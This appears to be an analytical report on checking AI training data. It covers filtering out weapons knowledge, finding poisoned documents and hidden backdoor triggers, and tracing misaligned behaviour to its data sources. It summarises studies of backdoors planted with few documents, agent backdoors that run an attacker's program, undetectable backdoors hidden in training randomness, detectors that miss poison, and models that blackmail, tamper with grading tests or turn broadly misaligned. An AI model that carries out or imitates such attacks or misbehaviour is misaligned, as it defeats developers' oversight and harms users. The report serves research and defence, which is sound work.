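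Filtering also changes a model's tendencies less than its knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, whereas tendencies such as producing toxic text or complying with harmful requests do not depend on particular facts. In other researchers' experiments, removing toxic text sometimes made models easier to manipulate. Verifiers should therefore not treat evidence that filtering removes knowledge as evidence that it makes a model behave well.

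Only tests of the model can show what it can do. These range from quizzes to studies of whether people perform a task better with the model's help. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) describes how Amazon used both kinds. The model scored 71% on a multiple-choice test of chemistry related to weapons, up from 66% for an earlier Amazon model. A high score is a reason for concern, but factual recall is only part of what a weapons maker would need.

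The tests should also include what a determined attacker would try. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes tests on versions of Apertus from which the developers had removed the tendency to refuse. These versions produced realistic-looking weapons recipes, but none was enough on its own for someone to make a weapon at home, and none added to what was already on the web. The tests did not cover biological or nuclear weapons, which the developers considered beyond a home attacker's means. For a model trained on filtered data, a verifier would also supply relevant documents in the prompt, allow web searches and fine-tune the model on related material.

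A failed attack does not prove that a better one would fail, but evidence about the training data can make a low test score more convincing as a sign that the model lacks dangerous knowledge. A model may score low because it refuses to answer, withholds knowledge it has, or lacks the knowledge. The last explanation becomes the most likely if the verifier has good evidence that the filter worked and fine-tuning does not quickly restore the ability.

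### Raising the cost of misuse

Filtering can be worthwhile even if it does not make misuse impossible, especially for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The developer cannot monitor how people use such a model or withdraw the copies, and users can train away its refusals. O'Brien and colleagues report that earlier safeguards added after pretraining usually failed within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, while their filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of related biology text.

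Maiwald and colleagues estimate that such an attack on a 6.9-billion-parameter model would cost less than $100 in computing time, so the dispute is mostly about what else an attacker would need. O'Brien and colleagues expect data to be the main obstacle, because creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and dangerous material would be harder to collect. This argument is plausible for text but weak for protein models, because most of the relevant sequences are already public. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* similarly argues that filtering slows or deters people who would misuse open biological models but does not stop them.

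Attackers also need less and less technical skill. The forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* argues that AI agents can increasingly do the engineering for an attacker, which leaves cost as the main barrier. A filter that would have stopped an amateur in 2023 may not stop the same person with a capable coding agent.

Developers may be able to make the missing knowledge even harder to restore. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered out medical text and also trained the model to predict such text badly. At one billion parameters, an attacker needed more than 20 times as many tokens of medical text to make this model match an unfiltered one as they needed with filtering alone.

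Methods like this complicate the verifier's work because they use the hazardous text during training. Roland and colleagues direct what the model learns from such text into separate parts of the network, which the developer can switch off. *Mark, Don't Erase* keeps hazardous sentences in the corpus and puts a special marker before each one so that the model can learn which requests to refuse. In all of these cases, a search of the training data would find dangerous material but would not show whether the released model could use it. The verifier would have to check how the developer used each document and then test the model.

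### The danger of publishing what was removed

A developer can safely publish the list of documents it removed to avoid contamination, but a list of documents removed for containing dangerous knowledge would be a guide to that material. Even if every document were already on the public web, the list would spare an attacker the work of finding them. If O'Brien and colleagues are right that collecting good data is the main difficulty in undoing a filter, publishing the list would remove much of the filter's protection.

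A developer could also reveal the list of removed documents by accident, since anyone who has both the raw corpus and the filtered version can compare them. The classifier that flags hazardous documents for removal is sensitive too, because people could also use it to find them.

Researchers already hold some material back for this reason. O'Brien and colleagues published their code and models but not the documents their filter had removed, even though the subject matter was fairly harmless. Maiwald and colleagues withheld their models, the filtered and removed data, and the fine-tuning code, which makes their results harder for outsiders to check. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) goes further and proposes controlling access to some of the data itself. It sorts pathogen data into five levels, based on how much each type could contribute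 to dangerous abilities in a model trained on it. Such controls would also make filtering harder to undo, because attackers without the data could not fine-tune a model on it.

A developer can still publish some facts about its filtering without giving readers a guide to dangerous material. These include the broad categories it filtered, the number of documents it removed from each, the share of hazardous documents its filter caught in tests, and the source of the test documents. It can also publish a cryptographic commitment to the filter and the removed documents, so that it cannot later substitute others. But someone has to read both removed and kept documents to find out whether the filter removed the right ones. Confidential inspection by a verifier with the right expertise and security suits this better than publication. A cryptographic proof that the agreed filter ran on the whole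 corpus could support the inspection, but it would not show that the filter works well.

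## Looking for poisoned data and hidden triggers

Poisoned documents are harder to search for than weapons knowledge because they can be about any subject. An attacker who wants them to stay in the corpus will also try to make them look ordinary, and may need very few of them.

### How few documents are enough

The estimate that 250 documents can plant a backdoor comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control some percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%, which becomes an impractical amount of text as corpora grow. Souly and colleagues tested whether success depends instead on the number of poisoned documents.

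The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest learned from 260 billion tokens. They also trained the two smaller sizes with half and double that number of tokens per parameter. Each corpus had 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents mixed in at random positions. They trained each of the 24 combinations of model size, data amount and poison count three times, for 72 models in all.

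Souly and colleagues designed the poison to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. To test this, they added the trigger to 300 prompts and measured the rise in perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text. A rise of 50 meant noticeably degraded text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size, even though the larger models were trained on more clean text. The attack failed with 100 documents. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one.

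In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues resumed training a half-trained Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data. However, the model needed more of them when many were packed into the same batch. They suspect that a model needs several successive updates on poisoned data to learn the behaviour. If so, an attacker who squeezed all 250 documents into one training step to avoid replay checks would probably fail.

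The German backdoor faded slowly when training continued on clean data alone. The speed varied across three runs that had mixed in the poisoned data differently, but three runs were too few for Souly and colleagues to say what makes a backdoor last.

The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed, and the model still refused when the trigger was absent. GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service, gave similar results. This backdoor is dangerous, but planting it requires access to the fine-tuning data, which strangers usually can't add to.

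The pretraining backdoors were harmless by comparison, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors would survive realistic post-training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that teaching a 13-billion-parameter model to produce gibberish does not prove that 250 documents could teach a much larger model to steal data.

### More harmful behaviour

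Later experiments tested more harmful behaviour, though on smaller models. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, some of them poisoned. They then used clean post-training to turn the models into agents that run commands on a user's computer. The backdoor was meant to make an agent download and run an attacker's program.

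When 0.1% of the pretraining tokens were poisoned, the largest agent issued the malicious command on 92.7% of test prompts if the trigger was ordinary text that a user's request might contain. It did so on 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string placed in material the agent had to read. Hu and colleagues gave the agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counted a success if any attempt produced the command, so the rate per attempt is lower. Without the trigger, the agents almost never issued the command, and they scored within a point of unpoisoned models on general benchmarks.

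But 0.1% of that corpus was about 500,000 documents, or 2,000 times as many as Souly and colleagues needed. Hu and colleagues also tried smaller amounts with the rare trigger, training one model for each. The agent issued the command on 20.0% of prompts with about 500,000 poisoned documents, 0.8% with about 50,000, and 1.4% with 2,500. Even the smaller amounts occasionally produced the dangerous behavior, but these results don't suggest that 250 documents would plant a reliable backdoor.

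It is also unclear whether larger models are more vulnerable. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the ordinary trigger's success rate rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 92.7% in the largest. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite trend in models poisoned to prefer one company to its competitor. After clean fine-tuning, a model with 65 million parameters retained about 40% of the bias, while one with 709 million retained less than 15%. The two groups planted different behaviours, and all of their models were small, so neither trend is a safe guide to frontier models.

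### Sampling and false alarms

Poisoned documents are hard to find by reading a sample of the corpus. The 13-billion-parameter model's corpus has 260 billion tokens, or 260 million documents if they average 1,000 tokens each. If 250 of them are poisoned, a random sample of 10,000 has about a 1% chance of including at least one. For a 95% chance, a verifier would have to read about 3.1 million documents, which would take one person 26 years of full-time work at a minute each. For the 22 trillion tokens of K2-Horizon, the number rises to about 264 million, again assuming 250 poisoned documents, since the number an attacker needs may hardly grow with the corpus.

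A program can scan every document, but when poison is rare, most of the documents it flags will be clean unless its false-alarm rate is extremely low. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) makes this point about collections that AI systems search for answers. The table shows the effect for the 260 million documents, under the generous assumption that the program flags all 250 poisoned ones.

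| Share of harmless documents flagged | False alarms | Flags that are real | Flags to read for a 95% chance of finding poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13 million | 1 in 52,000 | 156,000 |
| 0.1% | 260,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,100 |
| 1 in a million | 260 | About half | 5 |

Even the worst of these programs would leave the verifier only a twentieth of the data to read. But to support a claim that the data is free of poison, the verifier would need to know that the program misses very little, and would have to confirm that every item it flags is harmless.

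### Searches that scan everything

Some programs give each document an anomaly score, on the assumption that poison looks strange. That would probably work on the gibberish documents, but other poison looks unusually normal. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tested two such scores on poisoned fine-tuning data, one that flagged text with high perplexity and one that flagged examples the model still predicted badly after some training. At a setting that flagged up to 5% of clean examples, the perplexity score caught 2.8% of the poisoned examples for one benchmark and none for two others, which is worse than flagging examples at random.

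The scores failed because the poisoned examples were more predictable than the clean ones. Flagging the most predictable examples would have caught many of them but missed the gibberish. A verifier looking for unknown poison cannot tell whether to flag the most or the least predictable examples.

Filters that developers use to remove low-quality text don't help much either. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied tools that opponents of AI use to feed bad data to web crawlers. One of these, Poison Fountain, generates code and technical text with deliberate errors. Human reviewers found errors in 66.5% of a sample of its code documents. Yet a standard cleaning procedure kept 93.6% of its code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from the same kind of source. A quality classifier rated 42.6% of its text good enough to keep, compared with 11.2% of real English web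 pages, so filtering could increase the proportion of poison in a corpus.

Poison Fountain's output contains errors rather than backdoors, but Zhang and colleagues also tested the filters on three published backdoor attacks. The filters kept the poisoned examples at rates within 6.4 percentage points of the rates for the clean originals.

Asking an AI model to judge each document is more flexible, but not yet reliable. Six language models often disagreed with the human checkers about which Poison Fountain documents contained errors, although the humans agreed with one another almost perfectly. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a test of several anomaly detectors and an AI judge on 100 poisoned examples hidden among 5,040 clean ones. Most settings found none of the poisoned examples, although these made up about 2% of the data, a far larger share than in the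 pretraining experiments.

Clustering looks for groups of documents instead of strange individual ones. The verifier compares the internal calculations a model makes when processing each document, or the changes that training on each document would make to the model's weights. Poisoned documents may form a separate group because they teach the same behaviour. But *GradSentry* (2026), which reviews these methods, notes that they need enough data and struggle when the clean and poisoned groups differ greatly in size. With 250 poisoned documents among 260 million, that difference is extreme.

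Combining several signals does not solve the false-alarm problem. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter for images and captions that uses six signals. On collections with no poison, it removed 5% to 10% of the examples when they came from one source and 20% when they came from several. A developer might accept that loss to get safer data, but a verifier could learn very little from the flags about whether the data had been poisoned.

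The last kind of search checks where each document came from instead of what it says. Poison Fountain writes new text for every visitor, so searching for copies would have failed. Zhang and colleagues instead searched the records of Common Crawl, the public web archive, for the websites that serve such text, and found 564 different documents from three sites. They also scanned more than 443 million documents in FineWeb, a public training dataset made from Common Crawl, and found one page of meaningless text from a known trap for crawlers. The page's timestamp matched Common Crawl's record to the second.

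The usefulness of a source search depends on how accurate and complete the list of sources is. Reddit users had identified eight sites as serving such text, but the archive contained none from five of them, so flagging every page from a listed site would have raised false alarms. The list also omitted two sites, run by the developer of another tool, that accounted for 88.5% of the bad documents Zhang and colleagues found in the archive. None of the Reddit posts they collected had mentioned these two sites.

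Poison on respectable websites is even harder to trace, because a record that names the website would not show that a stranger wrote part of the page. Graf and colleagues studied text that strangers add through public comment sections, which they detected on 3.4% of pages in a sample from Common Crawl. They simulated adding poison to such pages and passed the results through the text extraction and filtering used for recent open models. They estimated that an attempt on a random page would have about a 0.13% chance of getting poison into the training data.

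### When someone already knows the trigger

Finding unknown poison before anything goes wrong is much harder than tracing a known trigger to its source, and full access to the data helps most with tracing. With an index like the one Xu and colleagues built, a verifier can find every exact copy of a trigger in seconds. In the DeepSeek R1 case, anyone with the training data could have searched for the malicious text, seen which code repositories it came from, and checked other files from those repositories. Other developers could have searched their own data for the same text.

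Such a search raises few false alarms for a rare string but many more for an ordinary phrase. If the phrase appears in one document in 10,000, a search of 260 million documents returns 26,000 matches, of which perhaps 250 are poisoned. The verifier can narrow the matches down to documents that also mention or demonstrate the bad behaviour.

Searching the training data won't always reveal a hidden trigger, because the trigger may not be there. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) poisoned less than 0.005% of the tokens and taught models a secret response to a secret prompt, even though neither appeared in the training data. They meant the method to help dataset owners prove that someone had used their data, but an attacker could use it too. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports a related problem, in which poison in harmless-looking examples survived even filters tuned to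 that particular attack.

When a text search fails, the verifier can try data attribution, which ranks training examples by how much they seem to have contributed to a particular output. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) describes a test on 5,000 fine-tuning examples, 5% of them poisoned. Given a prompt that triggered the backdoor, one method based on the model's internal representations identified the poisoned examples with almost 100% precision, while gradient-based methods did poorly.

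Other tests have been less encouraging. In one set of results in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026), a gradient method scored between 0.089 and 0.296 on a scale where 1 is perfect, depending on which aspect of the model's output the researchers used it to explain. Random ranking scored 0.105. A verifier can check a ranking by removing the top-ranked examples, retraining the model and seeing whether the backdoor is gone. Training a test model on only the suspicious examples is less reliable, because, as *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports, poisoned data that has little effect alone can plant a backdoor when mixed with clean examples.

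Someone still has to discover the trigger. If the data is unavailable, the verifier can try to recover the trigger from the model. *ToxScreen* (2026) provides about 800 deliberately backdoored models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, for testing methods of doing this.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that some triggers cannot stay secret once a defender has enough examples. Suppose an attacker wants a backdoor to respond to many different inputs that follow a hidden rule. The attacker labels some inputs as triggers and others as normal, and the model learns the rule from them. A defender with the model's weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can repeat the training and learn the rule too. The attacker therefore cannot use this method to teach the model a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn. Experiments on models with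 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with this. But the proof assumes that the defender already has examples of working triggers, so it does not help a verifier who only wants to know whether there is a backdoor.

### Clean data with a dishonest training process

A model can have a backdoor even if every document in its training data is clean. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, the company can get the model to approve any loan application by making tiny changes to it, such as altering the last digits of the amount.

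They prove two main results, both assuming that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve in a reasonable time. In the first, a bank can only submit applications and see the decisions. The company can use the mathematics of digital signatures to add a backdoor to any such model, and nobody without the key can feasibly find even one application that the original and altered models treat differently.

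In the second result, the bank can inspect everything, including the weights and the training data. The company runs the agreed training algorithm correctly on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. No efficient test can distinguish the resulting model from one trained honestly. The model would have a backdoor even if a verifier confirmed that the data was complete and clean and that the company trained on it. Replaying the training would not expose the tampering if the verifier accepted the company's random numbers.

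The second result covers only specific, simple kinds of model, so it does not prove that anyone can hide a backdoor this well in a large language model. It also does not show that poisoned documents are undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues thought that a backdoor planted through the data would probably leave traces that existing statistical methods could find, though that may be optimistic when the poisoned documents are a tiny part of a huge corpus.

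The remedy is to take control of the random numbers away from the developer. The verifier can supply them, several parties can generate them together, or the developer can prove that it drew them fairly. Choi and colleagues' method of computing the seed from the dataset is a partial remedy, because it limits the developer to about 4 billion seeds for a given dataset. But all these remedies assume an agreed training algorithm. If the developer also designs the algorithm, as frontier developers do, the verifier has to check the design too.

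### Whether publishing sources helps attackers

A list of training sources is useful to attackers as well as verifiers. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined ten datasets that consist of links to images. Some of the links pointed to expired domain names. For $60, an attacker could have bought enough of these names to control 0.01% of the images in either of two large datasets. The paper also showed that an attacker can use a predictable collection schedule to decide when to act.

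*Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) adds that attackers who know how a developer filters its data can design poison that passes the filters. It concludes that open data and weights do "not meaningfully help in detecting poisoned models". The poor results of most searches support this conclusion for unknown poison. The paper also cites a theorem by Goldwasser and colleagues as evidence that poison is hard to find in open data, but the theorem concerns tampering with random numbers, not documents. The paper acknowledges that openness can help with accountability and incident response. The ability to search for a known trigger matters most when responding to an incident.

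Developers can publish their sources and still reduce the risk of poisoning. If a dataset's maintainers publish a hash of each image along with its link, anyone who downloads the images later can discard those that have changed. The maintainers of six of the ten datasets added this check after Carlini and colleagues contacted them. The check also discards images that a website has only resized, so users lose some good data. For sites that anyone can edit, the maintainers can collect pages in random order, or wait long enough for moderators to undo malicious changes.

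Keeping sources secret would not stop a determined attacker. At the rate Graf and colleagues estimated, an attacker who knew nothing about a developer's sources would need to try about 190,000 random pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the training data. Secrecy makes the attack more work, but it also prevents outsiders from looking for the poisoned pages afterwards.

Souly and colleagues argue that publicity about poisoning favours defenders, because the attacker has to choose the poison first and the defender can then inspect both the data and the model. This is also a reason to publish data after training rather than before. Publishing it then can't help anyone poison the model just trained, though it does help attackers target the next one if the developer returns to the same sources. Developers have good reason to keep future collection schedules and exact filter settings private, because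 these are more useful to attackers and a verifier doesn't need them to search for a known trigger.

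## Tracing misaligned behaviour to its source in the data

When outsiders can see that a model blackmails an engineer, flatters its users or gives dangerous advice, its developer may say which part of the training data was responsible. Finding that material in the corpus is a first step, but it doesn't show that the material caused the behaviour, because a large corpus contains text resembling almost any behaviour.

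Investigators usually work in four steps. They describe the behaviour precisely enough to measure it, search the data for possible sources, estimate how much each one contributed, and retrain the model after removing the most likely sources or adding more of them. Only retraining can establish a cause. The earlier steps take fewer resources and help investigators decide what to remove.

Tracing misaligned behaviour to its source requires a measurement precise enough to show how the behaviour changes when the training data changes. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) asked each model 44 questions ten times each and had an AI judge score the replies from 0 to 9, counting anything below 3 as misaligned. Two such tests of a model that gives misaligned replies 45% of the time will differ by 5 percentage points or more about one time in seven by chance.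 Paulo and colleagues trained 12 copies of the model on each version of the data, which makes a difference of that size much easier to distinguish from chance.

An investigator should also remove an equal number of randomly chosen examples in a separate run, to check whether the model changed only because it had less data. Repeated retraining is usually too expensive for pretraining data, so investigators train smaller models or continue from a late checkpoint, and have to argue that the result carries over to the original model.

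### Searching for the model's words

The simplest method is to search the training data for text that the model has repeated. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a public tool that compares a reply from an OLMo model, an earlier generation of the Olmo family, with all of that model's training data. The largest model's training data contains 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens.

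The tool finds every stretch of the reply that appears word for word in the data and is not part of a longer match. It scores each stretch by multiplying the frequencies of its tokens, so long stretches and those with rare words tend to score lowest, and it keeps the lowest-scoring ones as the most unusual. For a typical reply of 458 tokens, it keeps 23 stretches. It then fetches up to ten documents for each one, merges overlaps, and ranks the documents by how well their vocabulary matches the whole conversation. The search takes about 4.5 seconds.

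An AI judge gave the tool's top document an average relevance score of 1.82 on a scale from 0 to 3. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat a match as a cause of the reply. The tool also depends on exact wording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with renamed variables. For snippets longer than 15 tokens, the tool scored 30 to 45 points below another method at ranking the true source highly.

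Text tracing is useful for finding the source of a false fact or a copied phrase, but much less useful for misalignment. A model that blackmails someone writes a new message to fit the situation, and the training data that led it to do so may not share a sentence with that message.

### Estimating influence

Influence functions try to predict the result of retraining without doing it. They estimate how a behaviour would change if one training example counted slightly more, as Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Concept Influence*. The investigator calculates how each weight would have to change to make the misaligned replies more likely, and then how each weight affects the model's loss on a training example. These two sets of numbers are gradients, and the influence of example *m* combines them:

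influence = −g_bᵀ H⁻¹ g_m

Here g_b is the gradient of the behaviour and g_m is the gradient of the loss on the example. H, the Hessian, describes how the loss curves as the weights change, and it corrects for some combinations of weights shifting more easily than others. The minus sign is there because training moves the weights in the direction that reduces the loss. A positive score is a prediction that giving the example more weight would strengthen the behaviour. For a model with 7 billion weights, H would have about 49 quintillion entries, so researchers approximate it.

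Paulo and colleagues tested the predictions by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, then repeating the training without a fifth of the examples.

| Examples removed | Misaligned replies |
|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| A random 20% | Almost unchanged |
| The 20% with the highest influence | About 40% |
| The 20% with the lowest influence | Almost 55% |
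| The 20% that a safety classifier rated most harmful | No significant change |
| The 20% that the classifier rated least harmful | About 47% |

The influence scores contain information that the harm ratings lack, because the examples that look worst do not necessarily do the most damage to the model's behaviour. In a second test, half of the advice was good. The classifier separated good advice from bad almost perfectly, and the influence scores did so less well. Yet choosing which examples to remove by influence changed the model's behaviour more effectively than using the classifier to choose them.

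Removing the most influential fifth of the training examples eliminated only about a ninth of the misaligned replies, probably because the remaining examples still contained plenty of bad advice. Training on a random 5% of the examples was enough to produce slightly more misalignment than training on the full dataset. A verifier who removes one suspected source and sees little change therefore cannot conclude that the source was harmless. Training on the suspected material alone is a useful second test. When Paulo and colleagues trained on different 5% subsets, between 20% and 60% of the resulting model's replies were misaligned, depending on the subset.

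The most influential examples also differed between models. Scores calculated on one model helped filter data for another, but worked best for the model that produced them. A verifier who wants to explain a particular model's behaviour should therefore calculate the scores on that model, which requires its weights.

### Screening with persona vectors

A faster method is to look for training examples that would push the model towards a trait such as malice or flattery. It uses a persona vector, a direction in the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) that corresponds to the trait. To find this vector, researchers prompt the model to display the trait and then its opposite, and subtract the average activations in the second case from the average in the first.

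They then screen each training example by comparing the reply in the dataset with the reply that the model would have given anyway:

score = v · (a_data − a_own)

Here v is the persona vector, and a_data and a_own are the average activations for the two replies. A high score means the example shows more of the trait than the model's own reply, so training on it should push the model toward that trait. A quicker version leaves out a_own, which avoids generating a reply for every example.

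Kowal and colleagues timed these methods on 1,000 examples. Influence functions took 1,161 seconds, not counting the time to approximate H. The full persona comparison took 142 seconds and the quick version took 57. At those speeds on the same hardware, scoring OLMo's 3.2 billion documents would take about 118 years with influence functions, 14 with the full comparison and 6 with the quick version. Many machines could share the work, but for now these methods suit fine-tuning data much better than pretraining data.

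Persona vectors worked well when the training data, such as openly malicious opinions, resembled the situations in which the model misbehaved. They were much less reliable when the connection was indirect. On a dataset of wrong answers to school mathematics problems, the quick version sometimes failed entirely to identify the harmful examples, and influence functions did better. The most accurate method was a hybrid that measures each example's influence on the persona vector instead of on particular replies, but it was as slow as ordinary influence functions.

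The quick version did best on a real dataset of conversations written by volunteers. Fine-tuning on all of it raised a model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67 and its score for "evil", out of 100, from about 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the 5% of conversations that the quick version rated safest also raised the instruction score to 67, but raised the evil score only to 0.8. The problem was small to begin with, but the result shows that the method can work on data that nobody designed to misalign a model.

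Different attribution methods often select different training examples. On three of four datasets, the scores from Kowal and colleagues' two gradient-based methods correlated at only 0.37 to 0.45, where 1 is perfect agreement. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim. For example, a developer could blame a dataset it bought rather than one it wrote. A developer would be more convincing if it named its method before seeing the results, or published the results from all the methods.

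### Emergent misalignment

Researchers sometimes know which data caused misaligned behaviour because they trained the model on it themselves. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. The models then sometimes gave dangerous advice or recommended that AI enslave humans when asked about unrelated subjects. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to about a fifth of a selected set of questions, up from almost none before the fine-tuning.

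Researchers call this emergent misalignment, because training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave much more widely. Betley and colleagues also trained models on the same insecure code, but changed the user's requests to ask for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. These models did not become broadly misaligned. This is strong evidence that the misalignment came from giving insecure code to someone who had not asked for it, rather than from the code itself. A verifier who received only the answers could not have told the harmful dataset from the harmless one.

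One explanation is that pretraining teaches the model many characters, including villains, and fine-tuning on bad answers makes it act more like one of them. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tried to find where those characters come from. They fine-tuned four open-weight models on bad medical, legal and security advice, and identified activation patterns that had become stronger. When they artificially strengthened one of these patterns in a well-behaved model, up to 62% of its replies were misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice.

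They then searched a million web documents for those that activated the patterns most strongly, and found fictional villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and cynical or mocking opinion pieces. The models' pretraining data is secret, so the documents came from an open corpus that probably resembles it. The search identified a kind of text but could not show that any particular document had influenced these models.

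Vetter and colleagues tested the connection by fine-tuning on the documents they had found. When they used the human-written text, lightly tidied and paired with a suitable request, at most 4.6% of replies were misaligned, and where the rate reached 4.6%, a third of the replies were incoherent. When an AI model wrote new questions and answers inspired by the same documents, the rate rose to 10.4%, with less than 10% of replies incoherent. The same procedure with random documents gave 4.0% under the same settings. The subject matter therefore contributed, but only when an AI model had turned it into conversations. However, fine-tuning imitates pretraining poorly, and they could not afford to test the connection directly by pretraining a model without such documents.

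### Text about misbehaving AI

Other researchers have varied the pretraining text itself to test whether models learn bad behaviour from what people write about AI. In *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), Anthropic researchers tested a narrow version of this idea by continuing a model's pretraining on generated documents that discussed whether Claude tends to cheat to get a high score, without showing how. Documents that described cheating as typical made the model flatter users more and occasionally tamper with the tests that graded its code. Later training removed the most serious behaviour.

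Tice and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data containing different amounts of text about AI. Adding synthetic documents about misaligned AI made the models more misaligned, while adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced their misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Post-training reduced the differences but did not remove them. These experiments show that text about AI can affect a model's behaviour, which supports Kutasov and colleagues' explanation of the blackmail. They don't show how much of any frontier model's behaviour comes from such text, because the added documents were more numerous and more directly relevant than ordinary web pages about AI.

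Anthropic has traced one odd behaviour to specific text. Its system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025) reports that early versions of the model sometimes brought up details from a fictional scenario in the company's research on deceptive AI. The pretraining data included published transcripts from that research. The source was unusually easy to identify because the scenario had distinctive names that could hardly have come from anywhere else.

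Most unwanted behaviour has a less obvious source. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes failures caused by accidental patterns in post-training data. Developers assemble this data from many datasets, each meant to teach one thing. If the requests in a coding dataset are unusually formal, for instance, the model may learn to answer any formal request with code. When asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Claude Haiku 4.5 said that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 13.

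Murray and colleagues looked for the causes of misaligned behaviour in Tülu 3, a model whose makers released all of its training data. Given a bad reply, their tool looks for a feature of the request, such as its format or tone, that occurs with the same kind of reply in the training data. To test whether this pattern was the cause, they also removed the suspected data and retrained the model. The problem lies in how the examples combine, and no single example need be wrong, so a verifier with only a sample from each dataset might miss it. Outsiders can find the same kinds of failure in Claude, GPT or Gemini, but cannot trace them to the training data because it is not public.

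### Traits that leave no readable trace

Sometimes the cause is in the data but nobody can see it there, as in subliminal learning. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues told one model, the teacher, to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed everything else from its output and fine-tuned a second copy of the original model, the student, on the numbers alone. According to Gisler and colleagues, the student then chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Misaligned teachers also passed on their misalignment, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations.

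The dolphin experiment described earlier found the effect in ordinary prose too, even when the paraphrased sentences insulted dolphins. Gisler and colleagues ruled out frequent mentions of dolphins as the cause by showing that students trained on an ordinary model's paraphrases of the same insults did not change significantly.

This seems to happen because a teacher and a student with the same starting weights share accidental connections. A preference for owls slightly changes which numbers the teacher generates, for no meaningful reason, and when the student is trained to generate the same numbers, its weights move towards the teacher's. Cloud and colleagues proved a version of this for a single small training step, whatever the data is about. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) found further support by adding random noise to the weights of both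 teacher and student. Noise should have weakened a hidden signal that depended on meaning, but the effect became 1.9 times as strong in one model and 1.3 times as strong in another.

The researchers also checked whether a verifier could find the signal by running the data through the original model. The model's activations showed no trace of the animal. Its gradients showed a partial trace when the researchers had created the teacher's preference by directly altering the teacher's activations, but none when they had used a prompt. They could see even the partial trace only because they knew which animals to look for.

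Subliminal learning occurs most reliably when teacher and student come from the same base model. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it also depends on how the student is trained. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. In their experiments, the effect appeared only with add-ons of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before a conversation. One student named the wolf in 50.4% of its replies with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt.

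These results make an accidental spread of traits through large training runs seem less likely, but they don't show that the data is safe. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, recovered the teacher's preference from datasets that had hardly affected the student. Small changes to the training method then made the same kind of student adopt that preference. The signal was already in the data, but whether the student adopted the preference depended on training choices that a dataset does not record.

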